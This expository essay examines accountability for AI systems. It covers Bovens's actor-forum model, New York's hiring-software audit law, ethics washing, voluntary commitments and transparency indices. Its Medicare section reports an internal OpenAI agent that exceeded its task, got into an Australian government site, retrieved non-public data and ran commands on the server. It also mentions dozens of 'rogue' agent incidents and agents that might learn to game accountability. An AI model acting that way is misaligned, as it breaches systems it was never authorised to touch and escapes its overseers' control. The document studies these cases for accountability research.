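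Even then, the decision need not rest with whoever is doing the work. A legislature can limit which data investigators may combine, and a court can decide hard cases. If responsibility were only what each profession made of it, the investigator's answer would be as good as anyone's. Do-Ngoc and Carmel do not think all answers are equally good either. They want organisations to explain such choices openly and give the people affected a lasting influence over them.

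### What interviews cannot show about harm

None of these researchers measured what happened to the people the systems were used on. The chatbot's safeguards may have kept users safe, or made it retain too little information to help someone who came back a week later. The investigator's methods may have freed victims, put innocent people under suspicion, or both. Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed no survivors and say they cannot assess the systems' effects.

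Interviews also depend on what people notice, remember and are willing to admit. Clara might have told an interviewer that her company took safety seriously, and she could truthfully have added that her program had never hurt anyone. Complaints are just as hard to interpret. A company whose ethics staff complain a lot may be more dangerous than its rivals, or it may have hired people who look for problems and feel free to mention them.

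Researchers can use interviews to explain how a known danger reaches the public without anyone deciding that it should. But to find out how often this happens, they would need to compare the interviews with test results, incident reports and the experiences of people such as Paul.

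## What accountability requires

Researchers can ask a company what it did, but the company can refuse to answer. Paul needs someone whose questions the developer of the triage model must answer. Many AI principles promise this under the name "accountability", a word that even specialists use in very different ways. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of the term.

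Researchers on government now widely use a narrow definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

### The parts of the definition

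Suppose a health regulator summons the triage model's developer after Paul's injury. The developer is the actor and the regulator is the forum. The regulator could instead summon the chief executive to answer for everyone, or each engineer to answer for her own part. Bovens treats the choice of whom to summon as a way to deal with the problem of many hands. A forum can also be a court, a parliament, a professional body or a single journalist.

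The developer has to justify its conduct as well as describe it. If it says only that it did not test the model separately on patients with diabetes, the regulator will want to know why the developer thought that was good enough. The regulator's questions matter because the developer chooses what to include in its first account. The regulator then has to judge whether the conduct was acceptable.

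Bovens says only that the actor "may" face consequences, because a good explanation can end the matter. But a developer that could face no consequences would only be supplying information. He counts bad publicity as a consequence, along with fines and dismissals. Cranefield and Oren add remedies from research on public services, such as correcting the error, compensating the victim and changing rules or training to prevent the error from happening again. Paul might well care more about these remedies than about a fine.

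People are held accountable after they act. Amira's power to block a release lets her control it in advance, but she becomes accountable for that power only if someone can later make her explain how she used it.

### Openness, blame and good character

A hospital that publishes its hiring program's selection rates every month is transparent, but it is not accountable if nobody has the right to make it defend the figures. There can also be accountability with little transparency, as when a regulator privately questions the developer about training data that the public never sees.

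Clara deserves blame for skipping her check, but she has never had to explain it to anyone. Ruth might answer all of a review board's questions without any damage to her reputation.

Accountability also differs from being conscientious, though Bovens has noted that people often use "accountable" to praise a person's character. A programmer who gives away a medical program, tests every version and publishes its faults may be conscientious but have no forum to answer to, while a careless company with a strict regulator may be far more accountable. Outsiders cannot see who is conscientious, so they need the regulator.

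### What the affected people are owed

Bovens's definition leaves open whether the forum includes the people who were harmed. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, argues that discussions of responsibility focus on the person who acts and neglect the person acted on. If a doctor cannot explain why the triage model ranked Paul so low, she does not fully know what she is doing when she follows the ranking, and she cannot answer Paul, who is entitled to ask why he waited.

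Coeckelbergh values technical methods that make a model's workings visible because they help people give such answers. A chart of the model's 40 most influential measurements might satisfy an engineer but mean nothing to Paul. He does not need the whole chain of causes either, since people rarely give or expect one. Coeckelbergh recommends asking those affected what kind of explanation they want. If a patient cannot ask for an explanation, others can ask on the patient's behalf. When decisions are made too fast for any explanation to come in time, as in high-frequency trading, he thinks society should consider whether to allow so much automation.

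Explaining a ranking to Paul is not enough for accountability in Bovens's sense, because Paul can ask questions but cannot demand the test records or impose a penalty. A hospital could explain every ranking to its patients and never have to defend the model to anyone with power over the hospital. A regulator could also hold the developer accountable without anyone telling Paul.

### AI agents that give accounts

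Most research treats an AI system as something for people to examine. Cranefield and Oren propose designing AI agents that take part in accountability. These agents would keep records in case someone asks, answer questions and demand explanations from other agents. Suppose the hospital's booking agent cancels an urgent appointment. An agent in the surgery department could ask for the reason, reject it and send back a corrected procedure before the booking clerk saw the cancellation.

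This could help people find and correct mistakes, but Cranefield and Oren offer a research agenda rather than a tested system. Two parts of Bovens's definition, explanation and consequences, are also hard to satisfy. Investigators would need logs to check the agent's explanation before they could rely on it. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it could face sanctions, but an agent might instead learn to give accounts that avoid the sanctions. The hospital still has to answer to its regulator, whatever the two agents tell each other.

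### A checklist

Bovens's definition and Coeckelbergh's addition suggest seven questions to ask of any arrangement that claims to make someone accountable:

1. Who has to answer, and for what?
2. Which forum can call them, and is it independent of them?
3. Do they have to explain and justify their conduct, and by when?
4. Can the forum ask further questions and check the answers against evidence?
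5. Does it judge the conduct itself, or only the paperwork?
6. Can anything follow, both for the actor and for the people harmed?
7. Do the people affected get an explanation they can use?

### New York City's law on hiring software

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses such software to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it no more than a year before use. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, using the same kind of ratio as Amira. The employer must publish a summary of the results. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it on them.

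On paper, the law answers the first three questions well. The employer has to answer, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is the forum, and there are deadlines. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited program for 30 days could therefore owe up to $500 + 29 × $1,500 = $44,000 for that alone.

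The law is weak on the fifth question because it sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the program without breaking this law, though it might face a claim under other discrimination laws. The employer does not have to justify the result either. The audit also leaves out age and disability, two of the grounds on which Derek Mobley sued Workday.

The law's scope is another problem. Under the department's rules, the law covers software only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule human conclusions. A hospital whose ward managers "also consider" the program's score could decide for itself that the law does not apply, and it would not have to tell anyone.

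In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of this by having 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. An outsider cannot tell whether the other employers broke the law, used no such software or decided that theirs fell outside the rules. The researchers call this "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided they did not have to publish them.

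The Office of the New York State Comptroller, which audits public bodies, reported on the department's enforcement in December 2025. The department had received only two complaints about hiring software in roughly two years. When the auditors made test calls about such software to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls did not reach the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

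Relying on complaints was a poor way to enforce this law. A nurse who never receives the notice may not know that software scored her, so she has no reason to complain. The audit did not change the law's duties or fines, so any improvement has to come from the department, which largely accepted the comptroller's recommendations. If it has or can get the power, the department could start by requiring employers to declare which programs they use and why they consider any of them exempt.

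### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. No law like New York's specified what OpenAI had to publish or when. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, and someone had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a health research institute, it turned to the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data.

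| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the Medicare site |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |
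| 6 October | An OpenAI executive answers questions from a parliamentary committee |
| 10 November | The government announces plans for an AI safety regulator |

OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its staff had recorded the breach. The company sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, under the description "security vulnerability". It offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and wrote that it had found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), calls the timing and method of this first disclosure inadequate. It recommends that the government consider compulsory reporting within a fixed time, which suggests that OpenAI had no clear duty to report that way in June.

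Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney for the committee's hearing, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, stayed away. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026), the company admitted that it had handled the incident badly. Altman's absence may have reduced the publicity, but Kwon was senior enough to speak for the company, and whether the committee could check his answers matters more than which executive gave them.

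*Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported on 25 September that neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. An examination of archived copies of the website suggested that its code directed visitors to a page that needed no password, so the agent might only have followed the site's directions. OpenAI's email, which became public later, describes the agent making the server carry out instructions, reading parts of internal program files and creating a small test file. The website may still have been badly configured, but these actions seem to go beyond following a link. Independent experts could have tested both accounts if they had had the logs.

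The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, judged the OpenAI incident "completely unacceptable", though he thought its direct effects minor. The consequences for the company were weaker. It suffered embarrassment and promised changes, but none of these reports describes a fine or a prosecution. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is not clear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

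In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it intended to "take accountability" partly by helping Australia develop ways to disclose and respond to such incidents. The offer may be sincere and useful, but nobody can take accountability alone in Bovens's sense, because someone else has to question them and judge their answers.

Australia's planned AI regulator would supply several of the missing parts of accountability. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models, break mandatory safety rules or fail to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly. The government also accepted a recommendation to consider new criminal offences. One would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company has not taken reasonable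 steps to prevent the harm. The government has not set the penalties and plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

The government also had to answer for its own conduct. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email, and news of the breach took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The government answered to Parliament, and the minister released the emails after a senator asked for them. The emails give a better account than the government's first public statements. On 10 November, when the government had published only the review's recommendations, the deputy prime minister said the review showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections". The full text also finds that the government had not designed its procedures for this new kind of incident. Both statements may be true, but readers could not have learned the second from the recommendations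 alone.

### Internal and external audits

A parliament can ask why a company sent an email to the wrong inbox, but few of its members could inspect an agent's logs, so that work falls to auditors. Cranefield and Oren describe two old traditions behind this division of labour. In ancient Athens, officials had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year and could face trial if they lost its confidence. Auditors checked a steward's accounts of an estate against clear standards. An audit works best when people already agree on the standard, while a hearing lets them argue about what it should be.

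*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method for companies to audit their own AI before releasing it. The auditors first decide what the audit covers and what harm the product could do. They then work out who is involved in building it, collect documents such as model cards, test the product and weigh the risks. They could recommend dropping the product altogether. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, illustrated the method with invented products, so the paper does not show how often managers would follow such advice.

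External auditors differ a great deal from one another, and comparing "internal" with "external" as if there were only two kinds hides this:

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Power to impose consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own staff | Training data, unfinished models and colleagues | Low, since managers set their pay | Can advise against release, or block it if the rules allow |
| Firm the company hires | Whatever the contract allows | Partial, since the company pays and may not hire it again | Can refuse to approve the product |
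| Uninvited researcher | Usually only what any user can see | High | Publicity |
| Public authority | Whatever the law allows | High, if it resists political and industry pressure | Fines or bans, where the law provides them |

Only an auditor with early access could have found the rule about diabetes before the triage model was used on Paul. Raji and colleagues are right that internal auditors have this advantage, and they accept that such auditors may share their employer's blind spots. An internal audit can give a forum evidence, but it does not replace the forum, because the company would still be answering to itself.

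Publicity can be effective, however. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from three companies that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but for no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test the following year, the three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Programs from two companies that the first audit had not named were wrong for 22.5% and 31.4% of these women. This suggests that being named made a difference, though five companies are too few to be sure. The researchers could run these tests because anyone could submit photographs, whereas an outsider could not so easily submit 2,000 job applications to a hospital.

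Under New York's law, employers hire the auditors, receive the results, and publish them only if they think the law applies. It would be better if the department also received every audit and chose some programs to test again. Developers could show their trade secrets to the department's experts without publishing them.

### When giving accounts gets in the way

More reports and hearings do not always make people behave better. Cranefield and Oren cite the political scientists March and Olsen, who observed that people who expect to account for themselves become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power argued that organisations reshape their work to produce whatever auditors can check. Under Local Law 144, for instance, a hospital could publish an excellent ratio for women as a whole and never check the ratio for women who had taken a career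 break, the group that Amira missed. Managers might then defend the program because it had passed.

In a 1999 review of psychological experiments, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more self-critically if they know before forming an opinion that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that is well informed, cares how they reached their decision, and has views they do not know. People who learn this only afterwards tend to defend what they have already done. Most of the experiments tested individuals on short tasks, so it is uncertain how well the findings apply to a company with lawyers.

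They still suggest how someone like Amira should be asked to account for her decisions. If she knows in January that an outside reviewer will ask her in June why she chose her measure of fairness and which groups she did not test separately, she has a reason to think about both in January. A reviewer who asks only whether the ratio was above 0.8 gives her no such reason. The amount of paperwork should also depend on how dangerous the system is, because a small developer that spends its time on paperwork has less left for testing.

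Defensiveness can also stop a company from looking for problems. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own past runs, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to report. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident gives it a reason not to look. Australia's planned standards would also require companies to identify and manage serious risks, so the regulator could treat a failure to search as a violation. It could then be more lenient with a company that searched, found something embarrassing and reported it the same week.

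## Whether responsible-AI frameworks change company conduct

No regulator enforces most responsible-AI frameworks. The company that sells the hiring program could publish fairness principles and give Amira the power to block a release, then withdraw the principles and dissolve her team a year later. In most places, this would be legal. Critics conclude that such frameworks mainly protect companies, while defenders think even a voluntary promise changes what other people can demand of a company.

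### The charge of ethics washing

As an argument, the charge has four premises:

1. A company writes its own framework, so it can leave out whatever would cost it most.
2. It also enforces the framework, so outsiders rarely learn of a breach and cannot penalise one.
3. It can drop the framework when a competitor gets ahead.
4. Until then, the framework persuades legislators that a law is less urgent.

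If all four are true, frameworks deter regulation more than they deter harm.

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepted that companies use the language of ethics to defend self-regulation, but she also criticised "ethics bashing", in which critics treat ethics as nothing more than company codes and boards. People need moral philosophy to explain what is wrong with a product, or with a powerless ethics board. Gijs van Maanen argued in 2022 that ethics is easy to misuse because it concentrates on principles and theories, which a powerful company can adopt without changing its conduct. He would start with questions about a particular case and its politics. For the hiring program, that might mean asking who gains when a hospital stops reading applications.

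Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, write that a company can refuse to join a voluntary measure, join and do nothing, do only part of what it promised, or act in ways that nobody can verify. They add that a public promise may give the illusion of significant action. Customers hear these promises too. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* observes that terms such as "responsible AI" feature prominently in large technology companies' marketing.

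The first three premises describe many frameworks well, but the fourth is hard to establish. The companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023 said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force, and the United States still has no general federal law on AI. That fits the charge, but Congress might not have passed one even without the commitments. The European Union adopted its AI Act after the largest wave of company principles, so frameworks do not reliably prevent regulation, though they may delay or soften it.

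### Roles, records and promises

Defenders of responsible-AI frameworks argue that other people can make use of them. Amira's role lets her stop a release, and her records help an investigator later. A public promise can also acquire legal force. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. In 2012 Facebook settled the commission's charges that it had misled users about privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over allegations that it had broken the terms of that settlement. California's lawsuit against OpenAI also relies partly on what the company told the public about safety.

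California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The penalties give developers a reason to follow their frameworks, but because developers still write the frameworks themselves, the penalties also give them a reason to promise less.

Voluntary commitments can outlast government orders. President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the companies' commitments.

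### The teams that closed

A company can easily abandon part of its framework, as several did in 2023 and 2024. Besides the changes at Microsoft and Meta, OpenAI dissolved its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

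OpenAI partly replaced the team with a board committee that can delay a model's release. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the company to restructure in October 2025, they obtained commitments that preserved the committee's power to stop a release. Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks that require stronger precautions as models gain dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

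The new arrangements have more formal power than many of the old teams had, but they cover a narrower set of harms. For example, a framework about biological weapons does not address hiring software that unfairly rejects job applicants.

This history partly supports both sides. OpenAI closed the team less than a year after announcing it, and no one could make it keep its promise about computing power. But the promise included a specific number, so Leike and journalists could say what the company had failed to deliver. The closures don't show that companies did less safety work overall, because some of the staff continued it on other teams.

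### Having a policy

A company can have a policy, follow it, and cause less harm as a result, but a study of one of these outcomes may reveal little about the others.

The largest study of whether companies have AI policies, the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. Researchers used a language model to extract only explicit information from the companies' public documents. Staff checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

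| What the company reports | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| Any assessment of AI's impact | 28% |
| A strategy that follows a formal governance framework | 13% |
| A policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |

Companies were much more likely to announce a strategy than to describe a safeguard. The figures don't show how many companies have safeguards they didn't mention. Thomson Reuters, the information company behind the foundation, wrote in an article that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments", but the study found only that they did not report any.

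Companies look better when researchers ask them directly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a survey of business leaders, run with the consulting firm McKinsey. The share of organisations reporting no responsible-AI policies fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. Some of the policies that leaders reported may be internal documents that the other study could not have found. Leaders may also count a single page of principles as a policy.

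### Keeping promises to the White House

Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring whether companies follow their policies. They studied eight commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting unreleased ones from theft. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

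The average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators and Apple met four. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Only Google and Inflection met the indicator on empowering trust and safety teams, which required a company to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or authority. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy.

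A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. A company may, for example, have good reasons to keep its defences against theft secret. Other scores may be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of the 16 don't make models that produce either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

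The study also doesn't compare the companies' conduct with what they would have done without the commitments. The seven that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some companies may have promised what they were already doing. The commitments included no way to monitor compliance, though the White House could have asked each company to report what it had changed.

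### Transparency that rose and fell

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on 100 indicators of transparency about how they build their main model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025.

The rise in 2024 is fairly good evidence that outsiders can influence companies. The indicators stayed the same, but the researchers asked companies to submit reports. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators.

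The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, because the researchers changed many indicators, made several stricter and scored some companies for the first time. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, which is better evidence of a retreat. Some companies also stopped disclosing particular facts. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but it did not in 2025.

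IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a high one. Publicity can therefore lead the lowest-scoring companies to improve without leading the rest to reach high scores.

OpenAI ranked first in the study of White House commitments but second to last among the six companies that the transparency index has scored every year. The results are compatible because the studies used different indicators and covered different periods, but a company could still advertise whichever result it preferred.

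Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, proposes a test of whether AI companies are sincere about openness. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke in favour of openness in September 2026, and both companies could immediately publish how much computing power they used to train each model, because they already know the figures. A company might reply that publishing them would help its competitors, but it would then have to admit that its openness has a limit.

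### Governments have the same gap

Governments also announce more than they carry out. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* gives the results of the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI. Adeleke and colleagues revised the index's method to assess implementation more closely. Experts in 135 countries gathered evidence covering November 2023 to September 2025. The average score was about 35 out of 100. Where a framework was active, the experts found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases.

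The results suggest that governments are more willing to offer help than to accept limits. Seventy-two countries had frameworks for retraining workers, but only 39 had frameworks for protecting them. More than half had a framework on AI transparency, but just 18% required disclosure of the AI systems that governments use.

Of 215 recent frameworks, 164 were not binding. In the Global South, non-binding frameworks were more common and implementation was less common. This may mean binding rules work better, but richer countries also have more staff to carry out any kind of rule. The index does not measure company conduct, and a new office or training programme can count as implementation whatever it achieves.

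### Nineteen incidents or eighty

Companies give up little when they publish principles, but disclosing their own failures can hurt them. In October 2026, *Fortune* reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. A month later, California's attorney general put the number of known incidents at 80, according to *The Straits Times*.

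If both figures counted the same thing, OpenAI had published less than a quarter of the cases. But the figures may not be comparable, because one published case can cover several events and the attorney general may have used a broader definition. Outsiders can't determine this without a shared definition of an incident and access to the company's records.

OpenAI's reports support the defence of voluntary frameworks in one respect, because the company published cases that embarrassed it and a prosecutor then used its publications in court. But OpenAI also chose what to publish and when, and it took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. British Columbia is suing the company, alleging that it failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later carried out a school shooting.

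Ranking companies by the number of incidents they publish would be misleading, because the company that searches hardest for incidents would come last. Common reporting rules would make the numbers comparable only if someone also checked how thoroughly each company had searched.

### Developers who ask for rules

Some developers now say voluntary measures are not enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law for the most advanced developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

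David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry controls its regulator or shapes the rules to suit itself. Large companies can benefit from expensive rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. If compulsory tests cost $5 million, they would take 0.05% of the revenue of a developer earning $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $10 million.

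Amodei's plan reduces this danger by covering only the most advanced developers. But those developers could still gain too much influence over the regulator, for instance if most qualified evaluators had worked for them or hoped to. Legislators can guard against this by limiting evaluators' moves to and from these developers and paying evaluators from public funds. A rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still be a good rule. A better test is whether the regulator could stop that company, and under this plan the government could block Anthropic's own training.

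A company can sincerely support a rule that it would not follow alone, though critics may ask why it doesn't simply adopt the rule. It can let in outside testers on its own, but if it alone waits 90 days, it may lose customers to a company that doesn't. Wang and colleagues make the related point that measures which depend on coordination are less likely to succeed if they are voluntary.

A company also risks little by asking for rules that the government is unlikely to pass. Linford (2026), in *AI oversight emerges as labs ask, Washington resists*, reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the United Nations for global rules in September, while a White House adviser told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" them. The companies' conduct is better evidence than these requests. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only two of the 16 companies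 in the White House study with agreements that let the US government's AI Safety Institute examine their models directly. These agreements give their calls for outside testing some credibility, though either company could presumably have ended its agreement.

### Less harm

None of the studies of promises and transparency measured harm. The AI Index survey comes closer because it covered organisations' incidents as well as their policies. Far more organisations had policies in 2025 than in 2024, but the share that reported an incident stayed at 8%. Among organisations that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. Stanford HAI also cites the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, which recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025.

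These figures do not show that policies fail. If a company doubles its use of AI and its incidents rise from four to six, its incident rate per use has fallen by a quarter. A good policy may also lead staff to notice incidents they would once have missed. The database relies largely on journalism, so its total also grows when reporters take more interest, and it is biased towards English-language media and prominent cases.

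A quarter of respondents said their policies had reduced the number of incidents, up from 17% the year before. These figures do not show that the policies work, because business leaders may want to believe that policies they introduced were effective, and the survey did not compare similar organisations with and without such policies.

A randomised trial could test the effect of a responsible-AI framework. Suppose 40 hospitals plan to adopt Paul's triage model. Researchers pick 20 at random to add a framework immediately, with separate tests for each common disease, a monthly review and a named doctor who can switch the model off. The other 20 add it a year later. During that year, doctors who do not know which hospital each patient attended review records from both groups and count harmful delays. The researchers could not rely on the hospitals' own incident reports, because the framework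 would probably make staff report more delays even if fewer occurred.

If harmful delays affected two patients in 1,000 without the framework and one in 1,000 with it, the trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more in practice, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar results. Forty hospitals could still supply enough patients within the year.

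Researchers could study hiring programs without a randomised trial by sending employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in a career break. They could do this before and after the EU's rules for hiring programs take effect in December 2027, both in the EU and in countries without such rules. If the penalty for a career break shrank more in the EU, the rules would be a likely reason. Researchers could also use this method to test a voluntary framework instead of binding rules, by sending applications before and after companies adopt it.

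Neither design would work for the largest AI developers, because there are too few of them and the worst harms are too rare to count. Researchers would have to measure something else, such as how often a company's agents break rules in tests the company has not seen. A falling rate would not prove that fewer agents will break into someone else's system, but it would be better evidence than another published framework.
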